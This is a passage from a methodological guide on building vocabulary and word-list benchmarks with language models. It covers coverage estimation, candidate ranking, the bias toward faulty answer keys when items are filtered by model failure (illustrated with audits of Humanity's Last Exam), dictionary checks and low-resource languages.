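Asking a model whether anything is missing is a poor way to decide when to stop collecting candidates. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions.

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture for a similar problem. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

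Suppose model A gives 200 valid words, model B gives 150, and 120 are on both lists. Model A has found 80% of B's words. If B's words are a fair sample of all the valid ones, A has found about 80% of those too, and the estimated total is:

N = 200 × 150 / 120 = 250

The joint list has 200 + 150 − 120 = 230 words, so it seems to be 92% complete.

The method assumes that A is no more likely to have a word because B has it. Similar models break this assumption because they favour the same common words, such as *lamb*, and miss the same rarer ones, such as *leveret*. If the true total is 400, two unrelated lists of these sizes would share about 75 words. These lists share 120, and the extra overlap pushes the estimate of the total down. The joint list covers 230 of the 400 words, or 57.5%.

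An error of this size can happen in practice. In the peer-review study, the two models' coverage figures imply that both models found about 27.5% of the reviewers' issues in common. Capture–recapture would estimate their joint coverage at roughly 90%, but it was actually 53.5%.

Other estimates need only one model and several runs. They rely on singletons, the words that appeared exactly once, since many singletons suggest that more words are still to come. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies one such estimate to language models. With *k* distinct words among *n* words in total, and f₁ singletons, the estimated number of possible words is:

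S = k × n / (n − f₁)

Qiu and colleagues' counts show what this estimate can and cannot reveal:

| Source of the F words | Distinct words | Singletons | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 people | 476 | 201 | 536 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 | 236 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 20 | 74 |

GPT-4.1's list of 73 words is almost complete by this measure, although people found more than six times as many. The estimate covers only what GPT-4.1 would produce if someone kept sending it the same kind of prompt, so it leaves out words that the model would never list.

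The statistician Anne Chao refined this estimate by also using f₂, the number of words that appeared exactly twice. In its usual form, her formula estimates the number of unseen words as f₁² / 2f₂. With 20 words seen once and 10 seen twice, the estimate is 20 unseen words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's method to model outputs and treats the result as a minimum that holds only for the sampling process used.

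These estimates are therefore better evidence that words are missing than that the list is complete. If an estimate shows many missing words, the builder should keep collecting candidates. If it shows almost none, the builder should change the prompt or the source before trusting the estimate. The best second catch is a list that no model wrote, such as a sample of suitable words from a dictionary or an expert. Those sources also favour common words, but they are less likely to have the same gaps as a model.

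### When the proposals lean one way

A long enough list can still be lopsided. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee (2025) tested whether text-to-speech systems choose a male or a female voice for instructions such as "Act like a nurse". To find occupations, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 100 "commonly gender-stereotyped occupations", the gender people associate with each one, and a reason for the association.

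The test therefore depends partly on which jobs the model labels as stereotyped. If a speech system gives nearly all beekeepers a male voice, but GPT-4o does not label beekeeping as a stereotyped job, the test may miss this bias. And because the list contains only occupations labeled as stereotyped, a high proportion of biased ones is weak evidence about occupations in general.

As safeguards, Kuan and Lee took some of their 109 occupations from WinoBias, an existing dataset for measuring gender bias, and selected the rest by hand from GPT-4o's suggestions. Manual selection can remove poor suggestions but cannot add occupations that GPT-4o missed. WinoBias can add some of these, though its makers also chose occupations with gender bias in mind. The final list still has both *mechanic* and *mechanician*, so one job counts twice.

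Kuan and Lee compared the voices for each occupation with the voices for neutral instructions, such as "Act like a person", and tested whether the proportions of men and women differed. They did not use GPT-4o's gender labels as an answer key, so GPT-4o could affect which occupations they tested but not the direction of a result. To find biases that nobody expects, a builder could draw occupations at random from official employment statistics.

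## Ranking the candidates and deciding where to cut

Repeated prompting can produce far more candidates than an expert has time to check. GPT-4.1 proposed about 2,500 gender words for Görge and colleagues, and the annotator saw 324 pairs. A good word ranked below the cut is left out of the benchmark, just as if no model had proposed it, so how the candidates are ranked matters as much as the prompting.

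### Five ways to order candidates

| Order | What comes first | What tends to fall below the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in a corpus | Common words, including words that are common in some other sense | Rare and specialised words |
| Order in which the model produced them | Words the model most readily connects with the prompt | Less obvious words, good or bad |
| A model's rating of familiarity or difficulty | Familiar or difficult words, as the prompt asks | Words the model misjudges |
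| Recurrence across runs | Words the model keeps repeating | Words it produced only once |
| Model failure | Hard words and faulty items | Items that models already get right |

Ranking the list of young animals by frequency would put *kid* near the top, mostly because people use the word for children, and *leveret* at the bottom, although *leveret* plainly belongs on the list. The same effect put *community* above *protestant* when Görge and colleagues ranked words for Christians. Frequency is more useful after an expert has accepted the words, for instance to spread the items evenly from common to rare.

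The model's own order avoids the problem with *kid*, but it favors the words the model tends to produce first, so *lamb* still comes long before *leveret*. Ranking words by how often they recur has the same bias. In the experiment with words that begin with F, requiring each word to appear at least twice would have removed 73 of the 226 words from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 201 of the 476 from people, even though a word that only one person in 106 thinks of can still be a correct answer.

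### How well model ratings match people's

Psychologists use norms to study language. These are lists of words with average human ratings for properties such as familiarity. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) explains how to get such ratings from a model. In its main example, the familiarity of English words, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings. This rose to 0.9 after fine-tuning, which is further training on words that people have already rated.

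Even with correlations this high, a cut based on the model's ratings will misplace some words. If both sets of ratings are roughly bell-shaped, then at a correlation of 0.8, about one in five words in the model's top half belongs in the bottom half by human ratings. At 0.9 it is about one in seven. Correlations also tend to be lower when the words are all of a similar kind, so a cut would probably misplace more words in a list made up entirely of rare ones.

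Models often give whole numbers, which leaves many words tied at the cut. Conde and colleagues get finer ratings from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. If a model gives *zucchini* a 10% chance of a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, the rating is:

0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3

The guide is strict about validation. It advises researchers to:

- Compare the model's ratings with human ratings of the same property, and not publish ratings from a procedure that nobody has validated this way. Where no human ratings exist, researchers should collect them, ideally for a few thousand words.
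- Include words whose ratings have never been published, because a model may have memorised the published ones.
- Measure how well people agree with each other. If the human averages have a reliability of 0.8, no model can be expected to correlate with them above √0.8, or 0.89.
- Test whether the model's ratings predict other data, such as reaction times, as well as human ratings do.
- Look for systematic errors. GPT-4, for instance, overrated the similarity of words with opposite meanings.
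- Send each word in a separate query, because earlier words in a conversation can influence later ratings.

The guide also says that model ratings should for now only supplement human ones, and that researchers should not rely on them for words that people have not rated. This is hard to reconcile with the last step of its method, which is to rate such words. How much validation is sensible depends on how the list builder uses the ratings. Using them only to set the order in which an expert reads the whole list can do little harm, but ratings used to remove words before anyone sees them need to be compared with human ratings.

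A familiar word can still be a hard test item. In *Sakura at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1*, Nohejl, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted difficulty from the results of a British Council vocabulary test for speakers of Chinese, German and Spanish, rather than from opinions. In one item, a Spanish speaker sees *casa*, a sentence that contains it, and the letter *h* followed by blanks, and has to write *house*. The item's difficulty score, 3.07, is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, equivalent to about a 96% chance.

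The fine-tuned models' predictions correlated with the measured scores at above 0.91. A simpler model, which used features such as word frequency, length and spelling difficulty, reached a correlation above 0.77. The fine-tuning needed thousands of items with known success rates, which few benchmark builders have. The scores also reflect difficulty for human learners, and a word that is hard for them may be easy for a language model.

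### Models rank words better than they list them

In *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, the linguist Mark Davies compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini with two English corpora, COCA (a billion words of balanced American English) and iWeb (14 billion words from web pages). Both models are now old, but few other comparisons test ranking and listing on the same subject.

Davies first asked the models to rank five sets of five adjectives by frequency. In each set, such as *similar, silent, sticky, strenuous* and *scanty*, each word was at least twice as far down the COCA frequency list as the one before it. Davies gave the models the words in alphabetical order. GPT-4o ranked all five sets correctly, and Gemini's only mistake was reversing *central* and *confident*.

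In a harder test, GPT-4o and Gemini had to sort a mixed list of 25 adjectives into five levels, near ranks 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000. GPT-4o was off by 0.72 levels on average and Gemini by 1.04. Random guessing would be off by 1.6 on average, so Gemini did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Davies then asked the models for five adjectives near each of those ranks and looked up the words' actual ranks. The averages below come from his figures.

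| Requested rank | GPT-4o, average real rank | Gemini, average real rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 9,000 |
| 20,000 | 9,300 | 8,700 |
| 30,000 | 12,600 | 20,200 |
| 40,000 | 16,400 | 16,500 |
| 50,000 | 12,700 | 23,000 |

All 25 of GPT-4o's words and 22 of Gemini's were more common than requested. When asked for a word at rank 50,000, GPT-4o suggested *volatile* (rank 7,828) and Gemini suggested *ubiquitous* (rank 8,603). A builder who asks for very rare words may therefore get moderately common ones, and ranking the candidates later can't fix this because the rare words are not among them.

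The models also did poorly when Davies asked for the 20 most frequent words that fit a spelling pattern. Between a third and a half of their suggestions were not in the top 20 of either corpus. Gemini listed *fantastic* and *scientific* among words ending in *-istic*, even after he pointed out the mistake. A program can catch such errors immediately.

The results for phrases are less clear than Davies's summary suggests. In the phrase section of *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, he asked each model for the five most frequent phrases for each of 30 patterns, such as *dark* plus a noun. On average, two or three of each model's five phrases were not in the top five of either corpus. GPT-4o, for example, proposed *dark cloud* and *dark shadow* but not *dark side*.

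For four of the patterns, Davies then mixed the models' phrases with those from a corpus and asked the models to rank them all. He concludes that the models often preferred the corpus phrases to their own. This holds for GPT-4o. If each phrase found only in the corpus list is paired with each phrase found only in the model's list, GPT-4o ranked the corpus phrase higher in 157 of 191 pairs (82%). Gemini did so in 81 of 150 pairs (54%), close to chance, and put one of its own phrases first in seven of its eight rankings.

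If a good corpus exists, a builder has no reason to ask a model how frequent a word is. A model's ranking is more useful for languages without such a corpus, or for properties that can't be counted in one, provided someone first tests the ranking on words with known values.

### Good candidates that nobody selects

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) distinguishes candidates that a model never generated from those that it generated but that were then ranked low. The candidates were grading criteria rather than words. The tasks came from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a company signs a large deal. A typical criterion requires the summary of a report to state the total contract value of $43.2 million.

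OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the documents for each task and proposed criteria. The researchers developed the method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others. In those four, the model produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, while experts had listed 58 to 73. On average, the candidates covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

The team then ranked each pool by recurrence, without using the experts' list. A program turned every candidate into an embedding and averaged its similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool:

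s(c) = ⅕ × Σ cos(c, cᵢ)

Here *c* is the candidate, c₁ to c₅ are its neighbours, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. A criterion got a high score if the model had expressed it in many slightly different ways. For comparison, the team built an order that did use the experts' list, choosing at each step the candidate that covered the most remaining criteria. Nobody could use this order in practice, but it shows how much a better ranking could have recovered from the same pool.

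| Candidates kept | Coverage, ranked by recurrence | Coverage, order that used the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 candidates, the recurrence order missed more than half of the experts' criteria even though they were in the pool. Karkehabadi and colleagues call this difference of 52.7 percentage points the coverage–selection gap. It arises because the score rewards repetition. Ten versions of one criterion raise each other's scores and all rank at the top, although nine of them are redundant, while a criterion that the model stated only once ranks low.

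Recurrence was more useful for removing the worst candidates than for choosing the best. Dropping the 30% with the lowest scores raised F1 by 6.6 points. Two methods that let a model decide what to remove each lowered F1 by 9.8 points because they discarded useful but unusual criteria.

The study also compared ways of filling the pool. Adding a new search direction, such as going through the contract clause by clause or following one company's name across all the documents, raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while more output from the existing directions raised it by at most 1.5 points. For a word list, adding directions might mean asking for young birds, then young hoofed animals, then old hunting terms, instead of asking for young animals again.

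The exact figures are uncertain because the test covered only four tasks from one profession, and GPT-5.6 Sol both generated the candidates and judged which ones matched the experts' criteria, with no human check. It may have accepted too many matches, since it found far more than another model did in the peer-review study. Here, the ten best candidates per task matched about 28 expert criteria, or nearly three each, which is a lot for statements that are supposed to express the same requirement. False matches would also inflate the results of an order built to maximize matches more than those of other orders, so the true gap may be smaller.

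Word lists avoid part of the problem because a program can merge identical words, so *lamb* takes up one place however often a model repeats it. But ranking words by how often they recur still puts *leveret* near the bottom.

### Choosing the cut-off

Sometimes no cut is necessary. Conde and colleagues estimate that people can rate about 1,000 words an hour. Checking a word against several inclusion rules takes longer than rating its familiarity, but an expert could still check a pool of 400 words in an afternoon. In the due-diligence study, even keeping the most recurrent half of such a pool would have lost about 15 points of coverage.

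With thousands of candidates, a builder can test a cut by having the expert check a random sample of the words below it. Suppose 2,000 words fall below the cut and the expert accepts 8 of the 100 sampled. The best estimate is that the cut has removed 160 good words, with a plausible range of about 80 to 300. The builder should then lower the cut or rank the words another way. If the expert accepts none of the 100, the cut has probably removed no more than about 60 good words.

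A single ranking can also fill the list with one kind of word. Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest judging candidates by what each would add to those already chosen. A simple way to do this with words is to divide the candidates into kinds, such as birds, farm animals and wild mammals, and set a separate cutoff for each.

### Why keeping only hard items collects wrong keys

A quick way to build a difficult benchmark is to run several models on the items and keep the ones the models fail. This filter keeps items with hard words, but it also keeps items with wrong answer keys, because a model can fail an item for either reason.

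The draft list of young animals is the most extreme example of this effect. A builder who kept only the items that Model B failed would have just *cub*, *ewe* and *mare*, all of which are faulty.

Now take 1,000 items, of which 30 have wrong keys. Suppose that models answer 90% of the 970 sound items correctly and are marked wrong on all 30 faulty ones. The filter keeps 97 sound items and 30 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 24%. If *w* is the original share of wrong keys and *a* is the models' accuracy on sound items, the new share is:

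w / (w + (1 − w) × (1 − a))

| Accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% |

With better models, a larger share of the remaining items is faulty. In practice the effect is a little weaker, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the key and so passes the item. Filtering on one model's failures also lowers that model's score especially.

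Incomplete answer keys cause the same problem as wrong ones. In the benchmark of 429 rare words, many correct definitions didn't match the key, so a builder who kept only the words that the smallest models failed would largely be selecting words with synonyms missing from the key.

### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, made by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. Though it is not a word list, it is an example of selecting items by model failure. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors tried each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which human reviewers then reduced to the final set.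 The makers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields but did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, Scale AI offered rewards to people who reported major errors. According to Scale AI, community feedback and the removal of questions that a web search could answer cut the public set from 2,700 to 2,500.

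In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, excluding those with images. The audit combined expert review with FutureHouse's own AI tools. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that about 29% of the answers (±3.7 points) were incorrect or misleading according to published research.

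One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson, although laboratories have made only a handful of its atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave as a noble gas, and does not count as terrestrial matter in published tables. A model that gave a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong, which would have made the question more likely to enter the benchmark.

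The exam's makers responded with their own review of its biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the makers described as close to FutureHouse's method. They argued that such disagreement is normal in expert-level benchmarks. That may be true, and a disputed answer isn't always wrong, but a model that gives the dissenting expert's answer still loses the mark.

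The original questions may not have been unusually bad. If 25% of the 13,000 questions that got past the models were faulty, that is 3,250 questions, or less than 5% of the 70,000 attempts. Nobody has published an error rate for the questions that the models answered correctly, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the filter and how much from the prizes and short reviews.

A larger correction, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by its own experts. The team accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed only their explanation fixed, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys. When the answer was at fault, it was usually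 wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted. Wrong answers made up about 70% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

The corrections raised the models' scores by roughly 8 to 12 points on the full set. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, the gain was 30 to 40 points, with GPT-5.2, for instance, going from 14% to 52%. The ratio of the two gains implies that the team changed about a quarter of the questions tested. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that the new scores broke a tie. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding which answer keys were wrong. This may have moved some keys towards the answers models tend to give, which could explain part of the gain.

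The exam's makers have since started a regularly updated version. In September 2026 they also released a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%.

Builders can still use model failures to decide which answer keys to check first. An item that every model fails should enter the benchmark only after a person has confirmed its key. Zhai and colleagues flagged questions on which the models and the key strongly disagreed, and left the decision to an expert. In the vocabulary study, Nohejl and colleagues instead used model failures as an extra input to some of their difficulty predictions. They assumed that GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano know common words almost perfectly, so they took a low probability of a correct answer as a sign of a tricky item rather than a hard word.

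## Checking words against dictionaries and corpora, in English and in other languages

A program can look up each candidate word before an expert or a second model sees it. A dictionary shows whether the word exists, and a frequency count shows whether it is as common or as rare as the inclusion rule requires. Both checks take very little effort, and anyone can repeat them. Singh and colleagues used them to validate the 429 rare words that Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed.

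### Measuring rarity

For frequency they used wordfreq, a free tool that estimates how often people use a word in social media, news, books, Wikipedia and other web text. It can report frequencies on the Zipf scale, named after the linguist George Zipf:

Zipf = log₁₀(occurrences per billion words)

Each step of one on the scale is a tenfold difference in frequency.

| Words | Zipf value | Occurrences per billion words |
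|---|---|---|
| Median of the 429 rare words | 2.34 | about 220 |
| Most frequent of the 429 | 3.81 | about 6,500 |
| Lower limit of everyday vocabulary | 4.00 | 10,000 |
| Median of 100 common words, for comparison | 4.97 | about 93,000 |

The median rare word occurs about once in 4.6 million words. None of the 429 rare words reaches the everyday range, although two are more frequent than the least frequent of the 100 common words.

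### Six words with no recorded frequency

Six words had a frequency of zero, either because they were too rare for wordfreq to register or because the model made them up. To find out which, Singh and colleagues looked them up in WordNet and in web2, a word list taken from a 1934 Webster's dictionary, and found all six in both.

They then ran all three checks on the whole list. WordNet has 425 of the words, web2 has 420, and 423 have a frequency above zero. Every word passed at least one check, so there is no sign that Gemini invented any. The evidence is slightly weaker for the four words missing from WordNet. If web2 also lacks any of them, the only evidence for those words is a frequency above zero, which common misspellings also have.

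### What a lookup cannot test

These checks show that a word exists and is rare, but not whether it meets a list's rules about meaning. *Ewe* and *mare* are in English dictionaries, so both would pass an existence check for the list of young animals, even though they name adults.

They also do not show that the list represents rare English words in general. It contains the words that Gemini produces when asked for rare ones, and the published examples, such as *pusillanimous*, *gasconade* and *recondite*, sound literary. *Deuteranopia*, a form of colour blindness, is also rare, but a model may be less likely to produce it in response to such a request. If the whole list leans this way, a score on it is a poor measure of technical vocabulary. A builder could test for this by drawing a few hundred random words from a dictionary, within the same frequency range, and comparing the two sets by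 subject, part of speech and model scores.

A literary slant in the word list would do less damage to a comparison of words within the list than to a claim about how many rare English words a model knows. Singh and colleagues made such a comparison to test whether small models lose rare words when compressed, which means storing their internal numbers with fewer bits. In six of the seven smallest models that they could test at the strongest compression, the rarer a word was, the more likely the model was to lose its definition. Granite-4.0-H-1B, for instance, lost 57% of the rarest third of the words it had known and 37% of the least rare third.

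### An answer key with too few answers

A word can pass every check and still be a bad item if the answer key is incomplete. Singh and colleagues went through three versions of their scoring program before trusting one.

| What the program accepted | Scores of the uncompressed models |
|---|---|
| One synonym, in exactly the listed form | 0.19–0.46 |
| One synonym, in any form with the same stem | 0.27–0.56 |
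| About seven synonyms or phrases, in any form with the same stem | 0.62–0.94 |

The first version accepted *exhausted* but not *exhaustion*. The researchers became suspicious when some models seemed to define common words better after heavy compression. The second version fixed the word forms but still gave implausible results. Most models included a given rare word in their sentences more than 90% of the time, yet none scored above 0.57 on definitions. The researchers read the rejected definitions, found that many were correct but used a synonym missing from the key, and had Claude Fable 5 expand the key.

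Even the third version of the key was too strict. The eight smallest uncompressed models averaged about 75% when scored with the key alone. They would average about 87% if the key's decisions were combined with corrections from gpt-oss-20b, the main grader.

The key also accepted some wrong definitions, because it accepts any definition that contains a listed word. For example, "to reduce in rank" would pass as a definition of *allay* because *reduce* is in the key. For the uncompressed small models, about 5% of accepted definitions were wrong. After the strongest compression, this rose to 21%, while the share of rejected definitions that were correct fell from 63.7% to 25.6%. An incomplete key therefore lowers a good model's score more than a bad one's, and loose matching raises the bad model's score, so both errors make the gap between them look smaller.

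The damage in this study was limited because the researchers reported each loss as a share of the model's own starting score. Measured that way, the key and the grader differed by only 2.5 points on average across all the compressed models. A benchmark that publishes plain scores would not reduce the gap this way, and in this study the key's plain scores were about 10 points lower than the grader's.

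The human check of 20 entries in the answer key could not have caught the missing synonyms, because it tested whether the listed synonyms were right (precision) and not whether the list was complete (coverage). Twenty entries is also a small sample. A better test is to have a person read a sample of rejected answers. If some are correct, the builder can add the missing synonyms to the key and score every model again.

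### Separating the proposer, the key-writer and the grader

Singh and colleagues chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the main grader to keep it separate from the proposer and the key-writer, since OpenAI had made none of the tested models or the data. A second grader, Google's Gemma 4, was less independent because Google had also made the proposer and three of the tested models. They gave both graders only the word and the definition, in shuffled order, without the verdict in the key or the name of the model that wrote the definition.

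The separation was incomplete, because Claude models also helped write the scoring program and the researchers discussed the study's design with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They disclose this and name circularity as a possible limitation. As a check outside the models, one researcher looked up words in three online dictionaries and graded 65 definitions without seeing the program's verdicts, agreeing with gpt-oss-20b on 62. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, because the companies train them on much of the same text.

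### Languages with fewer reference works

Few languages have as many dictionaries and corpora as English. Wordfreq covers just over 40 languages. According to *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, have text in about 4% of the world's more than 7,000 languages, while human-made lexicons and word lists cover about 70%. In most languages, then, a builder may be able to check that a word exists but not how common it is.

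Even checking that a word exists may take months of preparation. Tigrinya, a Semitic language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has nine to ten million speakers, but the main dictionary used for *LLM Probe* (Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl, 2026) was not machine-readable. The researchers scanned it, corrected the scanning errors by hand, merged spelling variants and had native-speaking experts add words from printed dictionaries and teaching materials. The resulting lexicon has 7,234 English–Tigrinya pairs. Two linguists independently labelled 500 of them and agreed on 96% of the word matches. The benchmark took its words from these sources, so it needed no proposer, but a lexicon like this could also be used to check a model's candidates.

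In *Out-of-the-Box Graded Vocabulary Lists with Generative Language Models* (2024), Alfter compared models' word lists with lists drawn from language textbooks. Alfter asked each model for 100 words at each of five learner levels in English, Spanish, French, Swedish and Dutch. The share of each model's distinct words that were missing from the textbook lists ranged from 21% for GPT-4o to 44% for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

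Some of these were plainly wrong. Mistral-7B put *beef*, *milk* and *egg* on its French list and *autumn* and *january* on its Swedish one. It also invented Swedish words, such as *hedervidy*. Llama 3-8B wrote *fartyk*, apparently a misspelling of *fartyg* (a vessel).

Many other missing words were good. The Spanish textbook list lacked *gato* (cat) and *perro* (dog), and the Swedish one lacked *citron* (lemon). Numbers, greetings and phrases counted as missing because Alfter had limited the comparison to single nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Plurals and Dutch diminutives often failed the lookup too. The 21% and 44% are therefore not error rates. A failed lookup is a reason to have a person check the word, because automatic deletion would also remove good words.

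A successful lookup can also mislead. Mistral-7B's French list included *coche*, which is Spanish for "car". A French dictionary would confirm the word because *coche* also means "stagecoach" in French.

These models are old, and in English a current one can evidently produce hundreds of rare words without inventing any. But recent studies still find models using words from the wrong language when they write in less widely written languages. Tulu has over two million speakers in southern India but little presence online, and people often write it in the script of Kannada, a larger neighbouring language. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) found that models used Kannada words even when the prompt told them to use Tulu. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), GPT-4o mini reliably produced Hausa, a major West African language, when asked to, but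 whether it produced Fongbe, a language of Benin, depended heavily on the task.

That study used a program to identify the language of whole texts, which is harder to do for single words. For a word list, a builder could also look up each candidate in a dictionary of the larger neighbouring language. A supposed Tulu word that appears in a Kannada dictionary but in no Tulu source is probably a mistake, while a word found in both may be shared by the two languages.

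### Loanwords and valid answers

Some inclusion rules depend on a word's history, as in the Arabic–Hebrew benchmark, where loanwords were a separate category. In *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?*, Sousa Silva and Ahmadi (2025) asked three models to identify the loanwords in sentences from ten languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the best average F1, 0.466, followed by GPT-4.1 with 0.410 and Llama 3-8B with 0.231. Gemini's scores ranged from 0.168 in German to 0.697 in Chinese.

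The models often classified names as loanwords, as well as foreign words that a speaker had merely inserted into a sentence, such as *really* in a Kurdish sentence. A prompt that explained the difference between inserted words and loanwords reduced the second error, but models then rejected *deal* as a loanword in a French sentence, although French speakers use it routinely.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model on four-fifths of the same dataset, and it reached 0.851 on the rest. Part of its lead may come from having learned how the dataset labels words. The dataset pairs loanwords with native alternatives, and Sousa Silva and Ahmadi count *jazz* in Italian and *golfe* (golf) in Portuguese among the mistakes, though both words come from English. The prompted models' low scores may therefore partly reflect how narrowly the dataset labels loanwords. The test also used sentences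 and older models, so it gives no error rate for a current model checking a list. A builder who needs loanwords should still start from an etymological dictionary where one exists.

The best evidence on answer keys in a low-resource language comes from Khmer, the official language of Cambodia. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) scored answers to school questions by comparing them with reference answers that models had written. A program removed references that were badly formatted, duplicated, too short, too long or missing required keywords. One of the researchers then checked a sample of the rest.

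| Model (chat version) | Language | Passed the program's rules | Valid, of those that passed | Valid, of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Japanese | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Khmer | 58% | 52% | 30% |
| Qwen3 30B | Japanese | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | Khmer | 22% | 8% | 2% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it. At a rate of 2%, a builder would need about 2,000 candidates per question to get 40 valid references. Generating more candidates would not make the collection cleaner, because the program would keep passing the same proportion of bad ones.

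Across all versions of the two models, the share of valid references was 0–30% in Khmer and 29–68% in Japanese. The size of the gap is uncertain because each sample had only 20 to 50 answers and the Khmer and Japanese questions were different. These rates may not carry over to word lists, since the references were two or three sentences long and a model has fewer chances to go wrong with a single synonym. The weakness of the keyword check does carry over. Like a dictionary lookup, the check confirms that certain words are present, and about half of Gemma's Khmer references that passed it were still invalid.

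The finished benchmark has 18,274 references from nine models, most of them larger, and nobody checked the references individually. Comparisons between strong and weak models using these references matched a native speaker's judgment 97% of the time. Among the four strongest models the speaker rated, they matched only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### A multilingual benchmark that starts from English

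The usual way to make a word list for a language that lacks one is to translate an English list. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, did this to study how English meanings leak into LLMs' use of other languages. In one example, Llama 3.3-70B used the German word *Ladung* for a person's duty. The English word *charge* can mean a duty, but *Ladung* means a load, an electrical charge or an explosive.

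They built and ran the benchmark in four steps:

1. They chose 100 English words with many meanings in WordNet, such as *head*, *line* and *crown*.
2. GPT-4o translated each word into Russian, French, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, German, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi, with one translation per language. The prompt asked for nouns whenever possible and ruled out katakana, the script Japanese uses for most modern loanwords.
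3. Sixteen models each had to give exactly five meanings for every translated word, with three example sentences per meaning. The instructions were in the language of the word.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the meanings with dictionary entries that native speakers had reviewed, and marked each one valid or invalid.

The score, called the spilling rate, is the share of meanings marked invalid. It averaged 41% for the worst model, Llama 3.1-8B, and 20% for the best, Apertus-70B, which comes from the researchers' own universities.

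The first two steps largely determined what the test measures. The words have many meanings in English, so the test covers cases where English is most likely to cause errors. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it does not show how often models misuse Hindi words in general. A Hindi word with many meanings would be on the list only if GPT-4o happened to choose it as a translation.

The translator also affects how hard each item is. For *match*, another of the paper's examples, the Chinese translation means only the kind that lights a fire. With one valid meaning and five required, even a perfect model would get 80% on that item. A translation that meant a contest would have set a different limit. The researchers discard a model's answer if it stops after the meanings that really exist, so the test cannot reward the model for stopping there.

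Badanin and colleagues stress that the score is only for comparing models, since all of them face the same words. This reasoning supports comparisons within one language, but not between languages. The ban on katakana kept most recent loanwords out of the Japanese list, while the Portuguese and Italian examples include *link* and *cast*. Spanish had an average rate of about 41%, roughly double the 19–21% for French, Italian and Portuguese, and all 16 models had a higher rate in Spanish than in those three languages. The researchers suggest that differences in training data, borrowing from English or dictionary coverage could explain this. Because models from so many developers show the same pattern, the test itself is the likelier cause, either because the Spanish dictionary is less complete or because the translations have fewer meanings.

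The English list has problems too. It contains both *defense* and *defence*, so it has at most 99 different words. The stated rule was to take the words with the most meanings, but *run* and *set* are missing. *OpenGloss* (Bommarito, 2025) counts 57 WordNet meanings for *run* and 45 for *set*. A preference for nouns might explain some omissions, though the paper that presents the list states that preference only for the translations. Of the 16 English words in that paper's worked examples, only *slip* is on the published list.

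The dictionary entries helped the grader, Gemini, but did not make it reliable. It agreed with native speakers on 77% of meanings with the best of 11 prompts and on 63% with the worst. A difference of a point or two between models, such as that between Apertus-70B and OpenAI's o3-mini, is too small to mean much.

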